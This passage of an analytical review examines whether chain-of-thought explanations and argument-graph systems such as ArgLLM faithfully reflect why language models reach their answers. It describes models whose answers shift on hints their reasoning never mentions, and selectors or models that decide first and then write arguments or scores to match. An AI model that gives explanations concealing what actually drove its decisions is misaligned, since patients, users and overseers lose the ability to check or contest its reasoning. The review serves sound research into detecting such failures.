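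Much of this disagreement is over what should count as acknowledging the hint. The phrase search accepted any reference to what the professor believed, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that writes "the professor favours B, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to B has mentioned the hint without saying that it decided the answer. The stricter standard is the right one for judging an explanation, but it is harder to apply, and no single percentage from these studies should carry much weight. Whichever method is used, a fair number of answers changed because of something that the reasoning did not give as a reason.

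### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers have read too much into these results. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any short account must leave things out. On their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, and a test that only checks for the hint can't distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness.

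A hint test on three small models classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. One of the further tests on those explanations replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, because the model sees it in the prompt when answering, or through the reasoning, by changing what the model writes. To isolate the second route, they took the reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint, put it after the original question without the hint, and measured how likely the model was to give the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the probability rose for every model and task, even though the reasoning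 never mentioned a professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already reached. But the direct route was often about as strong, and in those cases the reasoning carried only part of the hint's effect.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts with Google's gemma-3-4b-it. They take the increase as a sign that the models were leaving the hint out for brevity. But a user normally gets only one explanation. If each explanation has the same chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which reaches 90% when p is about 13%. At that rate, a single explanation would leave the hint out about seven times out of eight. For hints hidden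 in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

These results also depend on a judge that was often wrong about which explanations mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked its decisions by hand and found that only 36% of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and that it identified only 31% of those that did. Their findings held when they repeated the two follow-up tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

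The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava show that an explanation can omit a hint and still contain reasoning that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to disclose every critical cause, which would include a hint that reversed the answer. An explanation that omits such a hint fails their standard, even if the rest of its reasoning affected the answer. The stricter standard suits the people who need these explanations most. A patient who wants to know why the assistant reported them is badly served by accurate reasoning that leaves out the email that changed the decision.

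### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether the reasoning text affects the answer at all seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model then reaches a wrong answer, the altered step probably led it there.

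With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without the inserted error fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. The model hardly needed its written steps on easy problems, but on hard ones it often followed them even when they were wrong. Similarly, the arithmetic models that Wang and colleagues trained were more likely to use the written step when working directly from the question would have taken more operations.

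Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the arithmetic problems and statements in the other tasks, which might have explained the difference, so they swapped the two kinds of error. False statements led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of the school arithmetic cases, and false numbers led to one in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, so difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error.

A model that recovers from an inserted error may still be using its written reasoning. It may write that the problem gave 3, not 7, and correct itself openly, as one would hope. Jia and Mu tried to separate open corrections from silent ones, but the split changed enormously with the wording of the judge's instructions. Only the rate of wrong answers was stable. They also tested no model larger than nine billion parameters, and a model trained for long reasoning carried far fewer errors through to its answer.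 The most capable current models can easily answer most everyday questions, so their written steps may often have no effect on the answer, but we can't confidently infer that from a nine-billion-parameter model.

An explanation needs to show both that the answer depended on the text and why the model wrote that text. Even the hard cases show only the first. A hint could have led the model to write the text without being mentioned in it.

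### Reading is not a test

Unfaithful reasoning can be hard to spot by reading it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to judge from the text alone whether chains of thought were faithful, then compared its answers with existing labels. On five sets of reasoning by a Qwen3 model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains) ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used the Qwen3 model's internal states averaged 0.75.

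Gema and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers tailored to a user's preference. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer improved its detection slightly when the preference came from the user's message, but made no detectable difference when a tool had supplied the preference. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a simple classifier read a model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. The classifier matched a language model that read the entire chain of thought in predicting whether the first model would use a hint.

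Many researchers rely on reading the chain of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on chain-of-thought methods as of June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim assumed that the chain of thought truly described the model's computation. Most of these used that assumption as part of a method, for instance by reading the reasoning to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% of all the papers relied on it for safety or for a decision to deploy. The share was 40% among the 35 papers on medical AI and 38% among the 37 on autonomous systems, but these are small samples. GPT-4o's classification is rough, but it would have to be very far off for the practice to be rare.

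### What the comparison comes to

A chain of thought can be faithful in a given case, but anyone who wants to rely on it has to test it. The results above suggest that the findings of such a test won't transfer well to another model, another kind of influence or an easier question. A hint test also detects only the influences that the tester thought to plant.

The verdict is computed from the argument graph alone, so that step needs no such test. In the medication case, an email, professor or answer key can change the verdict only by changing the graph. None of them can bypass the displayed arguments and affect the verdict directly, which is the kind of effect Zaman and Srivastava measured.

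The contrast is less sharp in Freedman and colleagues' own comparison, however. Their chain-of-thought system gave its answer in a new prompt, so a hint in the original prompt could affect that answer only through the written reasoning, much as it could affect ArgLLM's verdict only through the graph. The two systems still differed in the last step. On an easy claim, the chain-of-thought model could ignore the written reasoning and answer from its training, or it could give one sentence more weight than a reader would guess. DF-QuAD uses no outside information about milk or coughs, and a reader can work out from the graph how much weight it gives each argument.

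That is an advantage, but it covers only the last step. A hint that influences a chain of thought without being mentioned could influence the arguments a model writes for a graph, and the scores it gives them, in the same way.

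## The objection that the unexplained step has moved into building the graph

Critics accept that the verdict follows from the graph by a fixed rule. They object that nobody has explained where the graph came from. Write x for the case, f for the graph-building step, and g for the formula together with its threshold. The system's decision is then

decision = g(f(x))

The language model f turns the case x into a graph of arguments and scores, f(x), and the formula g computes the decision from that graph. The graph contains everything g receives, so it explains g completely, but it doesn't explain how f produced the arguments and scores.

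In ArgLLM, f consists of writing and scoring the arguments, and g consists of DF-QuAD and the 0.5 threshold. *MArgE* (2025), which describes a later system that uses several language models, points out that the original ArgLLM used the same model for both parts of f.

The graph-building step, f, largely determines the decision. In the smallest ArgLLM graph, with one supporter, one attacker and a root score of 0.5, the formula only compares two numbers. The system has already used whatever information it has about milk and coughs to choose those numbers.

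### Wrapping a black box

A company could have a neural network that decides whether a home-care assistant should tell the doctor, without anyone knowing how the network works. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the assistant tells the doctor if the number is at least 0.5. The company could then draw a graph that contains only the proposal to tell the doctor, with the network's output as the root score. DF-QuAD leaves the root score unchanged when there are no supporting or attacking arguments, so every verdict would stay the same. The company could now advertise that it computes each verdict from a displayed graph by a fixed formula. That makes the graph faithful by construction, but it doesn't explain any of the verdicts.

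Fixing the root score at 0.5 doesn't prevent this. If the network outputs a number p above 0.5, the company can add a supporter that reads "there are good reasons to tell" and score it 2p − 1. If p is below 0.5, it can add an attacker scored 1 − 2p. In both cases, the root's final score is p. For example, an output of 0.6 becomes a supporter scored 0.2, which brings the root to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With a little more effort, the company could split the supporter into several, have a language model write a sensible sentence for each, and choose scores that combine to the same total.

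ArgLLM itself could produce something close to the empty graph. If the model answered "N/A" when asked for an argument on each side, and had also estimated the root score, the verdict would depend on that estimate alone. Freedman and colleagues include the same procedure among the methods they compare with ArgLLM: the model states its confidence in the claim, and the program calls the claim true if the figure is above 50 out of 100. Few people would accept that figure as an explanation. (How far an estimated root score also decides the verdict when the graph does contain arguments is a matter for experiment.)

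ArgLLM's graphs usually aren't empty. But the company's graph is also "faithful by construction", so this property can't be what makes an ArgLLM graph a better explanation than a bare confidence score. Any improvement must come from the arguments and how the model scored them, and f produces both.

### Sentences the formula does not use

In the milk example, changing a sentence without changing its score did not change the verdict. Replacing every sentence in a 73-argument graph with nonsense would not change the verdict either, as long as the scores stayed the same, because the formula's input is only a tree of numbers with a plus or a minus on each link. A patient would read the sentences as the assistant's reasons, but the calculation doesn't use them.

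Faithful Chain-of-Thought has a milder version of this problem, because the interpreter ignores the comments in the program. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code. Removing the comments from the prompt examples barely changed accuracy on three of four sets of problems, but accuracy fell sharply on the fourth, which consisted of puzzles about family relationships. Even if the comments were nonsense, a reader could still check the program. For example, a reader can confirm that the 3 in the car-park program is the number of cars in the question, but has nothing comparable to check the health argument's 0.8 against.

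*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* partly addresses this. Its system, ArgEval, recommends treatments for a type of brain tumour, and its language model gives the arguments formal conditions that a program can test. For example, the program removes one argument against a treatment unless the tumour involves a part of the brain responsible for a function such as speech, or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. A doctor can compare that condition with the patient's record. However, the language model still wrote the condition, and any argument the program keeps still enters the formula only as a number.

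The designers can reply, probably correctly, that the wording still influences the scores, since a language model would presumably give nonsense a low score. But the graph records only the score, so the reader has to trust that the model chose 0.8 because of what the sentence about health means, and argument graphs were supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

### Swapping two scores

Swapping the scores in the medication graph without changing its sentences gives health 0.6 and confidentiality 0.8. The root's final score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.4, and the assistant keeps quiet. The original and swapped graphs contain the same considerations and explain opposite verdicts equally well. A patient who reads the original graph learns that health outweighed confidentiality, but not why health got the higher score.

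There may also be no correct score to compare against. Freedman and colleagues call the strength of an argument "quite subjective" and expect human raters to differ widely, so they judged the scores by whether the resulting verdicts were accurate. This is sensible for factual claims with known answers, but it does not help when people disagree about the verdict itself.

One could object that every explanation leaves some premises unexplained but can still be good. For example, a bank's decision tree explains why the bank refused a particular applicant without explaining why the income limit is £20,000 and not £25,000.

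That is a fair point, but the bank set its limit before the applicant arrived and applies it to everyone. An auditor can study the limit once and find out whom it excludes. In ArgLLM, an opaque model produces the decisive scores afresh for each case. Two patients in the same situation might get 0.8 and 0.6 for the same health argument. Each graph would explain its own verdict, but neither would show that the assistant had treated the patients differently. The designers' comparison with decision trees is therefore weaker than it looks, because most of a tree's decision rule is fixed and visible in advance.

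ArgEval is closer to a decision tree in this respect. Its model scores the arguments from clinical guidelines before it receives any patient's data, and the program uses the same scores for every patient to whom those arguments apply.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Researchers on text classification met a similar problem before argument graphs were used with language models. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems like the one Jain and colleagues built, in which a "predictor" sees only the words that a "selector" highlights. As with argument graphs, one function computes the decision from the output of another. This guarantees that the decision depends only on the highlighted words, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the resulting explanations can still be useless to the person reading them.

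They describe one failure as a Trojan explanation, which carries information in a way its reader would not expect. Suppose the selector highlights words near the beginning of a review if it classifies the review as positive, and words near the end if it classifies it as negative. The predictor could then ignore the words themselves and classify the review by their position. A user who saw the highlighted words would assume that their meaning had mattered.

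To test whether such signals exist, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for an early system and 54% for that of Jain and colleagues. On news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time for three systems. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted text also predicted the decisions somewhat better than the same counts for the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that any predictor used these signals. The signals could also have innocent causes, since reviewers often put their opinion at the end. But nothing in the design stopped a predictor from using them.

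A language model could similarly reach a verdict first and then pass it through an argument graph. If the verdict is to tell the doctor, the model can give the health argument a higher score. It needs no private code, because the stronger side wins under DF-QuAD. The reader takes 0.8 as the strength of that argument when it actually records the verdict, which is a case of leakage.

The number of arguments can also determine the verdict. ArgLLM prompts the model for one argument on each side, but the 2026 system of Freedman and colleagues prompts it for as many different arguments as it judges correct and applicable. Under DF-QuAD, three supporters scored at 0.5 each outweigh a single attacker scored at 0.8. A model that leaned towards telling could therefore produce that verdict by listing more points on that side, without giving any of them a suspicious score.

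Leaving out an argument can also determine the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that signals one category by omitting every sign of the others. In ArgLLM, suppose a claim has a root score of 0.5 and the model answers "N/A" when asked for an argument against it. A supporting argument scored at only 0.1 then raises the claim's score to 0.55, and the program labels the claim true.

In their other failure, the dominant selector, the selector makes the decision for one reason and passes on a different one, which doesn't require a hidden signal. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It has also learned to imitate the highlights that people choose, and people avoid giving a country as their reason.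 It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the system would have classified the review as positive.

The same problem could arise in the medication case. Suppose the patient's file mentions an old conviction for theft, and this inclines the model to report the patient. It writes that telling protects the patient's health and scores the argument 0.8. Without the conviction, it would have scored the same argument 0.5, the root's final score would have been 0.45, and the assistant would have kept quiet. The graph correctly shows that 0.8 exceeded 0.6. But a patient who objected to the conviction being counted could not tell from the graph whether it had been. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a long, mixed review of a book stand, from which a selector picks only the word "nice". Someone who says that the stand's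 sturdiness had no bearing on the decision cannot check this from the highlighted word.

In both failures, the system appears to select and then predict, but it actually predicts first, then selects and predicts again. A system that uses argument graphs would do the equivalent if it decided first, wrote arguments to suit, and then calculated the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg think the risk is greatest when training exposes both components to the final task. ArgLLM uses its language model without further training, so the model hasn't been trained to fit its arguments to the formula. Still, the prompts for the main arguments contain the claim, and a capable model may well lean towards a verdict before writing anything. Freedman and colleagues suggest that task-specific training could make ArgLLM more accurate. If that training rewarded correct verdicts, it would also reward the model for deciding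 first and choosing scores to match.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose acknowledging the early decision openly. The predictor classifies the full text, and the selector then finds words that lead the predictor to the same answer. The system presents these words as evidence for a decision already made. An argument system could likewise announce the model's verdict and then show a graph that supports it. This would be honest, but the designers could no longer claim that the verdict comes from the graph.

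### Whether models work out the answer first

Some evidence suggests that language models solve problems before handing them over. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a model translates a problem into a program and leaves the solution to the program or to a solver that the program calls. They collected 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks, and examined what each model wrote before its program. Although the prompt told the models not to solve the problems themselves, they did at least some of the solving in 85% of attempts and reached a complete answer in 77%.

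This did less harm than one might expect. Only 163 of the programs that ran (9%) used any part of the answer the model had already found, and most of the others solved the problem again from scratch. Of those 163, 47 just printed the answer, 88 had some of the model's decisions written into the code, and 28 searched for a solution in a way chosen to return the model's answer. These 28 resemble the dominant selector, since they perform a search whose result the model has arranged.

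When the model's early answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, whereas 32% of the 84 independent programs reached a correct answer. When the early answer was right, every program that printed it passed, so testing the output can't distinguish a program that found the answer from one that repeated it.

I would expect argument graphs to fare worse than these programs.

A solver searches for a schedule that meets every stated constraint, so its result can contradict the model's answer. In a one-layer argument graph, the formula only compares two scores the model assigned, and nothing in the case itself can reverse the result. A verdict the model formed in advance should therefore reach the output more easily than it would with a solver, although Amonkar and colleagues did not test argument graphs.

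Warning the models against solving the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing names, times and other details with placeholders, which the program filled in when it ran, removed 97% of it with no loss of accuracy. This remedy is difficult to apply to ArgLLM, because a model can hardly judge how much disclosure would protect a patient's health without information about what is wrong with the patient. ArgEval comes closest to this remedy, because it scores arguments before it receives the case.

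### The reply that the claim was always narrower

Defenders of these systems can answer that they only claimed to explain g, and several papers on related systems are explicit about this limit. Lyu and colleagues describe the translation stage, in which the model writes the program, as "still opaque", so they concede that the whole pipeline is not entirely interpretable.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, limit their claim of faithfulness in the same way. Their system, REFLEX, asks a language model which statements it believes and which statements follow from others, and builds a large graph from the replies. A solver then changes some of the true-or-false labels to remove contradictions with the lowest total penalty, and the system reads its answer from the revised graph. Kassner and colleagues say that the graph is faithful to the reasoning of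 "the overall system", but make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

REFLEX also shows why someone might want an explanation of the system rather than the model. In one example, the model answers that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that if both are true, heating ice leaves a puddle. But when asked directly whether heating ice leaves a puddle, it answers no. The solver changes this to yes, which is correct. An account of the model's own answer would therefore be a poor explanation of the system's answer.

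*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) translates problems into formal logic for a solver and guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition is slightly odd, because a solver given a mistaken formulation still computes its answer from that formulation, and an explanation that reports this is still faithful. A correct formulation is needed to ensure that the reasoning is about the problem the user asked.

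The condition is still useful because people can often check it for logic problems. For example, if the blue book is to the right of the yellow book on a shelf, the model should write that the blue book's position is the larger number. The designers of argument graphs could adopt the same condition, but they would have to define a correct score for the confidentiality argument.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe this limit for all of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. They write that explanations taken from the rules are faithful to that part of the computation but do not explain how the neural part produced its symbols. They also warn that a system can obey its rules while its symbols mean something unintended. For example, a driving system that must stop for both red lights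 and pedestrians may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. When it stopped for a pedestrian, its decision would be correct, but its explanation would cite a red light. If someone reused the system in an ambulance and allowed it to drive through red lights, it might not stop for pedestrians either.

A more positive defence is that people need readable points at which they can stop a system, even if they can't see everything that led to those points. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues for models with "checkpoints" that people can understand and change before the output appears. Yang accepts that an opaque computation may produce the values at each checkpoint. In one example, a customer-service system shows the size of a refund so that someone can check and correct it before the company pays.

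An argument graph can serve this purpose. A nurse could read the medication graph before the assistant contacts the doctor, object to the 0.8, and know how changing it would affect the formula's result. The nurse can do this without any theory of how the model chose the score, but must be able to recognise a bad score, which is harder than recognising a bad refund. A refund of £900 on a £90 order is plainly wrong, but scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would look just as reasonable if they were swapped. Yang also argues that a single checkpoint is not enough to trace a bad output to its cause, and a finished graph shows the model's work at only one stage.

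### What the two sides still disagree about

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the claim that a graph is faithful to the system's last step from the claim that it is faithful to the model. ArgLLM's graphs are faithful to its last step, and the critics don't deny this. Showing that they are faithful to the model would require evidence that the model wrote and scored the arguments for the reasons shown, and the way the system is built doesn't provide that evidence.

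The designers sometimes blur the two standards. Freedman and colleagues first say that language models can't explain their outputs in a way that reflects their "reasoning" and knowledge, but when reporting their results claim only that the arguments and the formula determine the final decision. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* applies both standards in the same comparison. It rejects chain of thought for misdescribing the model's internal reasoning, but credits argument graphs with faithful explanations because the system computes its verdicts from them.

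Neither an argument graph nor a chain of thought is guaranteed to meet the stricter standard. Even a chain of thought can meet the looser one if a program reads the verdict from its last line. That line then determines the verdict exactly, though it may contain only "tell the doctor". The graph's advantage is that its guaranteed part contains more, including every score and link and the effect of changing them.

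*Latent Debate* takes on a different task, explaining the model itself. It takes the model's internal states at different layers, measures how strongly each favours the word "True" or "False", and treats those states as the arguments in a QBAF. This gets closer to the model's computation, but a patient would not recognise those states as reasons in the ordinary sense. ArgLLM gives readable reasons but does not show that they influenced the model.

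People also disagree about what designers may call an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an explanation should be faithful and also match what its readers will assume about the process. Someone who sees scored arguments for and against telling the doctor will assume that the assistant weighed them and then decided. If the model decided first, that reader is mistaken, even though every number in the graph is accurate. Designers could prevent some of this misunderstanding by stating beside the graph that the formula computed the verdict from these scores and that nobody knows how the model chose the scores.

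It is still unclear how much the formula contributes to the answer. In REFLEX, the solver sometimes overrides the model, so explaining the solver's work gives the user important information about the answer. If ArgLLM's verdicts nearly always matched the answers the same model would give without arguments, the graph would still be faithful to the last step, but that step would have little effect on the verdicts.

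## Whether the arguments or the model's own score for the claim decides the verdict

ArgLLM can start a claim's score at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments can move it, or at the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Comparing the two settings gives a rough test of how much the arguments matter. If the arguments mostly determine the verdict, the starting score should make little difference to accuracy.

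### A direct answer inside the graph

Freedman and colleagues get the estimate with the prompt from their baseline without arguments, in which the model just states its confidence in the claim. They change only one word, in the last line. An estimated root is therefore the baseline's answer placed at the top of the graph, where the arguments can adjust it.

The arguments often have to change the score a lot to change the verdict. In the milk example, the opposing argument was stronger by 0.3, which was enough for ArgLLM to call the claim false from a neutral starting score. If the model had rated the claim itself at 0.8, the same arguments would have lowered the score to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, and ArgLLM would have called the claim true.

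For a root score b above 0.5, DF-QuAD turns the verdict to false only if

a − s ≥ 1 − 1/(2b)

where a is the combined attack and s the combined support. The attackers need a lead of 0.17 to overturn a root score of 0.6, 0.29 to overturn 0.7 and 0.44 to overturn 0.9. Even a root score of 1 falls to a lead of 0.5, so the arguments always have a chance, but the more confident the model is in its direct answer, the less likely they are to change it. Low root scores work the same way in reverse.

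### Accuracy with and without the direct answer

Freedman and colleagues tested both settings on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They ran seven models on all three sets and GPT-4o on MedClaim only, which makes 22 combinations of model and claim set. The table shows some of the results for graphs with one supporter and one attacker. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

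| Model and claim set | Confidence alone | Fixed root | Estimated root |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, MedClaim | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 22 combinations | 0.664 | 0.610 | 0.667 |

When the claim's starting score was fixed, ArgLLM was less accurate than the model's confidence score alone in 20 of the 22 combinations. When the model estimated the starting score, ArgLLM recovered the lost accuracy but on average was barely more accurate than the confidence score alone. In 18 combinations, the two were within two points of each other.

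This qualifies the finding that ArgLLM is roughly as accurate as chain of thought, because ArgLLM is clearly less accurate when the root is fixed and the arguments alone decide the verdict. Chain of thought averaged 0.689 over the same combinations, about two points higher than ArgLLM with an estimated root and eight points higher than ArgLLM with a fixed one.

Larger graphs didn't change the results much. Giving each argument its own supporter and attacker raised the average for a fixed root to 0.622 and lowered the average for an estimated root to 0.660.

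The strongest evidence that the arguments help is Mixtral's result on TruthfulClaim. Its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.81 when the arguments adjusted its confidence, a net gain of 20 claims. However, the gain fell to one point with the larger graph. Some of Mixtral's gain may also come from prompts that happened to suit it, because Freedman and colleagues chose them using Mixtral and Mistral on other claims from TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. In that pilot, adding arguments to an estimated root improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across the nine pairs of prompts. The pair they chose improved it by 2.5 points, the most of any pair.

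### Why a fixed root might do worse

The lower accuracy with a fixed root does not prove that the arguments contain little information, because the procedure could be failing to use some of it.

Ties are one possible cause. If the root starts at 0.5 and the model gives both arguments the same score, the claim stays at 0.5 and ArgLLM calls it false. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this happens to a true medical claim. The paper's system then has a language model compare the two arguments directly, which changes their scores to 0.7 and 0.4 and corrects the verdict.

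Ties would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. When half the claims are true, calling every tied claim false is right about half the time. If GPT-4o mini's fixed-root accuracy on StrategyClaim were 0.74 whenever the scores differed, a third of the claims would have to be ties to bring its overall accuracy down to 0.66. Freedman and colleagues do not report how many claims were tied.

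Another possible cause of the gap is a mistake in the prompt used to generate arguments. Under its wording, the model was to give an argument only if there was some chance that the claim was true, even when the argument was meant to attack the claim. A model that gave a claim no chance of being true might therefore answer "N/A" when it should have produced a strong attack. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, corrected the wording and reran both settings on the same claims, but the gap remained. With GPT-4o mini on StrategyClaim, accuracy was 0.646 with a fixed root and 0.742 with an estimated one, close to the original 0.66 and 0.74.

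### Later systems and newer models

*MArgE* shows more clearly how much the model's score for the claim contributes, because three small models write the arguments and a stronger one, GPT-4o mini, scores them. In one setting the claim starts with a score of 0.5, and in the other GPT-4o mini also rates the claim, on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". *MArgE* reports that rating the claim raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, by far the largest effect of any design choice tested.

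On graphs with one layer of arguments, accuracy rose from 0.715 to 0.837 on TruthfulClaim, from 0.695 to 0.797 on StrategyClaim and from 0.580 to 0.715 on MedClaim. GPT-4o mini answering by itself scored 0.802, 0.794 and 0.760, respectively. The small models' arguments may have improved accuracy on misconceptions but reduced it on medicine. This comparison is approximate because *MArgE* doesn't report the accuracy of the five-step rating by itself.

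When the claim started at 0.5, GPT-4o mini still scored every argument and was instructed to consider whether each one was factually grounded. Even so, accuracy was far below that of its direct answers. Most of the model's information about the claims entered the graph only when it scored the claims themselves.

Even when the root's score is fixed at 0.5, a model's own verdict on the claim can enter the graph. *MArgE* instructs two of its three argument-writing models to decide whether the claim is more likely true or false, then write mostly arguments for that side. The verdict can therefore affect how many arguments each side has.

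Most of these models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. The evidence from newer models is thin and mixed. The 2026 system of Freedman and colleagues, which fixes the root at 0.5, scored 0.585 with an untrained Qwen3-8B on a three-way test where direct answers scored 0.635. In the brain-tumour work, *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* reports that estimating the root made recommendations match the reference labels less often. How much an estimated root helps therefore seems to depend on how good the model's direct answers are for the task. A leading model today would probably get most of these factual claims right unaided, so its arguments would have few mistakes to correct. It might also write and score arguments better, but none of these experiments tests that.

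### Changing how the arguments get their scores

Zhou and colleagues also kept ArgLLM's arguments and formula but tried three other ways of scoring the arguments, including semantic entropy. This method samples several responses from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the responses are spread across the groups. If the model keeps producing the same point, the uncertainty is low and the argument gets a high score. Because this score measures consistency, a bad argument can also score high if the model keeps producing it.

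These methods need text that the model generated, but the root claims came from a dataset, so Zhou and colleagues still got every estimated root score by asking the model for its confidence. If a new method was worse, the experiment made the argument scores worse without changing the model's direct answer.

For Google's Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim, switching to semantic entropy cut accuracy from 0.656 to 0.466 with a fixed root. On 500 claims, 0.466 is indistinguishable from guessing. With an estimated root, accuracy fell only from 0.708 to 0.666. On TruthfulClaim, accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.516 with a fixed root but rose from 0.732 to 0.746 with an estimated one, a difference small enough to be chance.

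The same pattern appears across the three models, three claim sets and three replacement methods. In the smaller graphs, replacing the prompted scores cost an average of 9.5 points with a fixed root and 2.9 points with an estimated one, calculated from the published results. (Semantic entropy could not run on GPT-4o mini, which leaves 24 comparisons.)

The simplest explanation is that the useful information was mostly in the scores the model gave when asked directly. Each small graph has one supporter and one attacker, so when the root is fixed, the verdict depends almost entirely on the scores of those two arguments and is uninformative if they are. An estimated root adds the model's own score for the claim, which is fairly accurate by itself.

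A rough calculation supports this reading. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the replacement scores to span the range from 0 to 1. If the scores were pure noise, spread evenly over that range, and every root score were 0.9 or 0.1, the arguments would overturn the root about 15% of the time, whether or not it was right. In the original ArgLLM tests, Gemma 2's confidence alone was right on 71% of the StrategyClaim claims. Random overturning would reduce that to about 65%, close to the 66.6% observed with semantic entropy scores.

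With prompted scores and a fixed root, Gemma 2 still did much better than guessing, so its scores for the arguments were informative. A better scoring method might get more information from the same sentences. With Llama 3.1 on StrategyClaim, LUQ, which checks whether repeated samples agree with or contradict one another, reached 0.622 with a fixed root and 0.614 with an estimated one. Both figures beat prompted scores, and including the direct answer did not improve the result. But the margins are small, and Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

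### The root score missing from a published example

The ArgLLM paper's figure about Kepler's works doesn't show a root score. Support leads attack by 0.15, so for DF-QuAD to give the published verdict of true at 75%, the root score b must satisfy

b + (1 − b) × 0.15 = 0.75

which gives the root score of about 0.71 mentioned earlier. Freedman and colleagues do not state this number, and it assumes that the example used DF-QuAD, as their main experiments did. Quadratic energy would require about 0.74. Under either formula, the claim must have started well above 0.5.

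The figure contrasts this result with a direct answer and a chain of thought, which both gave "false". Weighing the arguments may not have caused the difference. If the root score was 0.71, the model already rated the claim as probably true when asked for a percentage, and ArgLLM would have returned "true" without any arguments. The difference from the direct answer could have come from asking for a number instead of a word, or from random sampling.

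Either the model's own score for the claim or the arguments would have been enough to produce this verdict. The arguments alone take a claim with a neutral starting score to 0.575. They raised this claim by only 0.04 from its estimated starting score, yet they are the only reasons shown in the graph.

Leaving out the root score weakens the guarantee of faithfulness, because the displayed graph then lacks part of what produced the result, and a reader who assumes a neutral start cannot reproduce the 75%. Adding the score would fix this, and *ArgLLM-App* does print base scores in its diagrams. The explanation would then be faithful to the calculation, but much of it would be the model's own 71% confidence in the claim.

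### What a comparison of individual verdicts would show

The arguments could change many verdicts even if accuracy stays similar. GPT-4o mini got 130 of the 500 StrategyClaim claims wrong with its confidence alone, and also got 130 wrong with an estimated root. These could be the same claims, but if the two sets of errors don't overlap at all, the two methods disagreed on 260 claims, more than half of the total.

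To find out, researchers would need to record three verdicts for each claim from the same run: one from the root score alone, one from the arguments with the root reset to 0.5, and one from the full graph. A program can recalculate all three from the saved scores without querying the model again. The verdicts need to come from the same run because, with random sampling, asking the model for a confidence figure twice could produce different verdicts even if the arguments had no effect.

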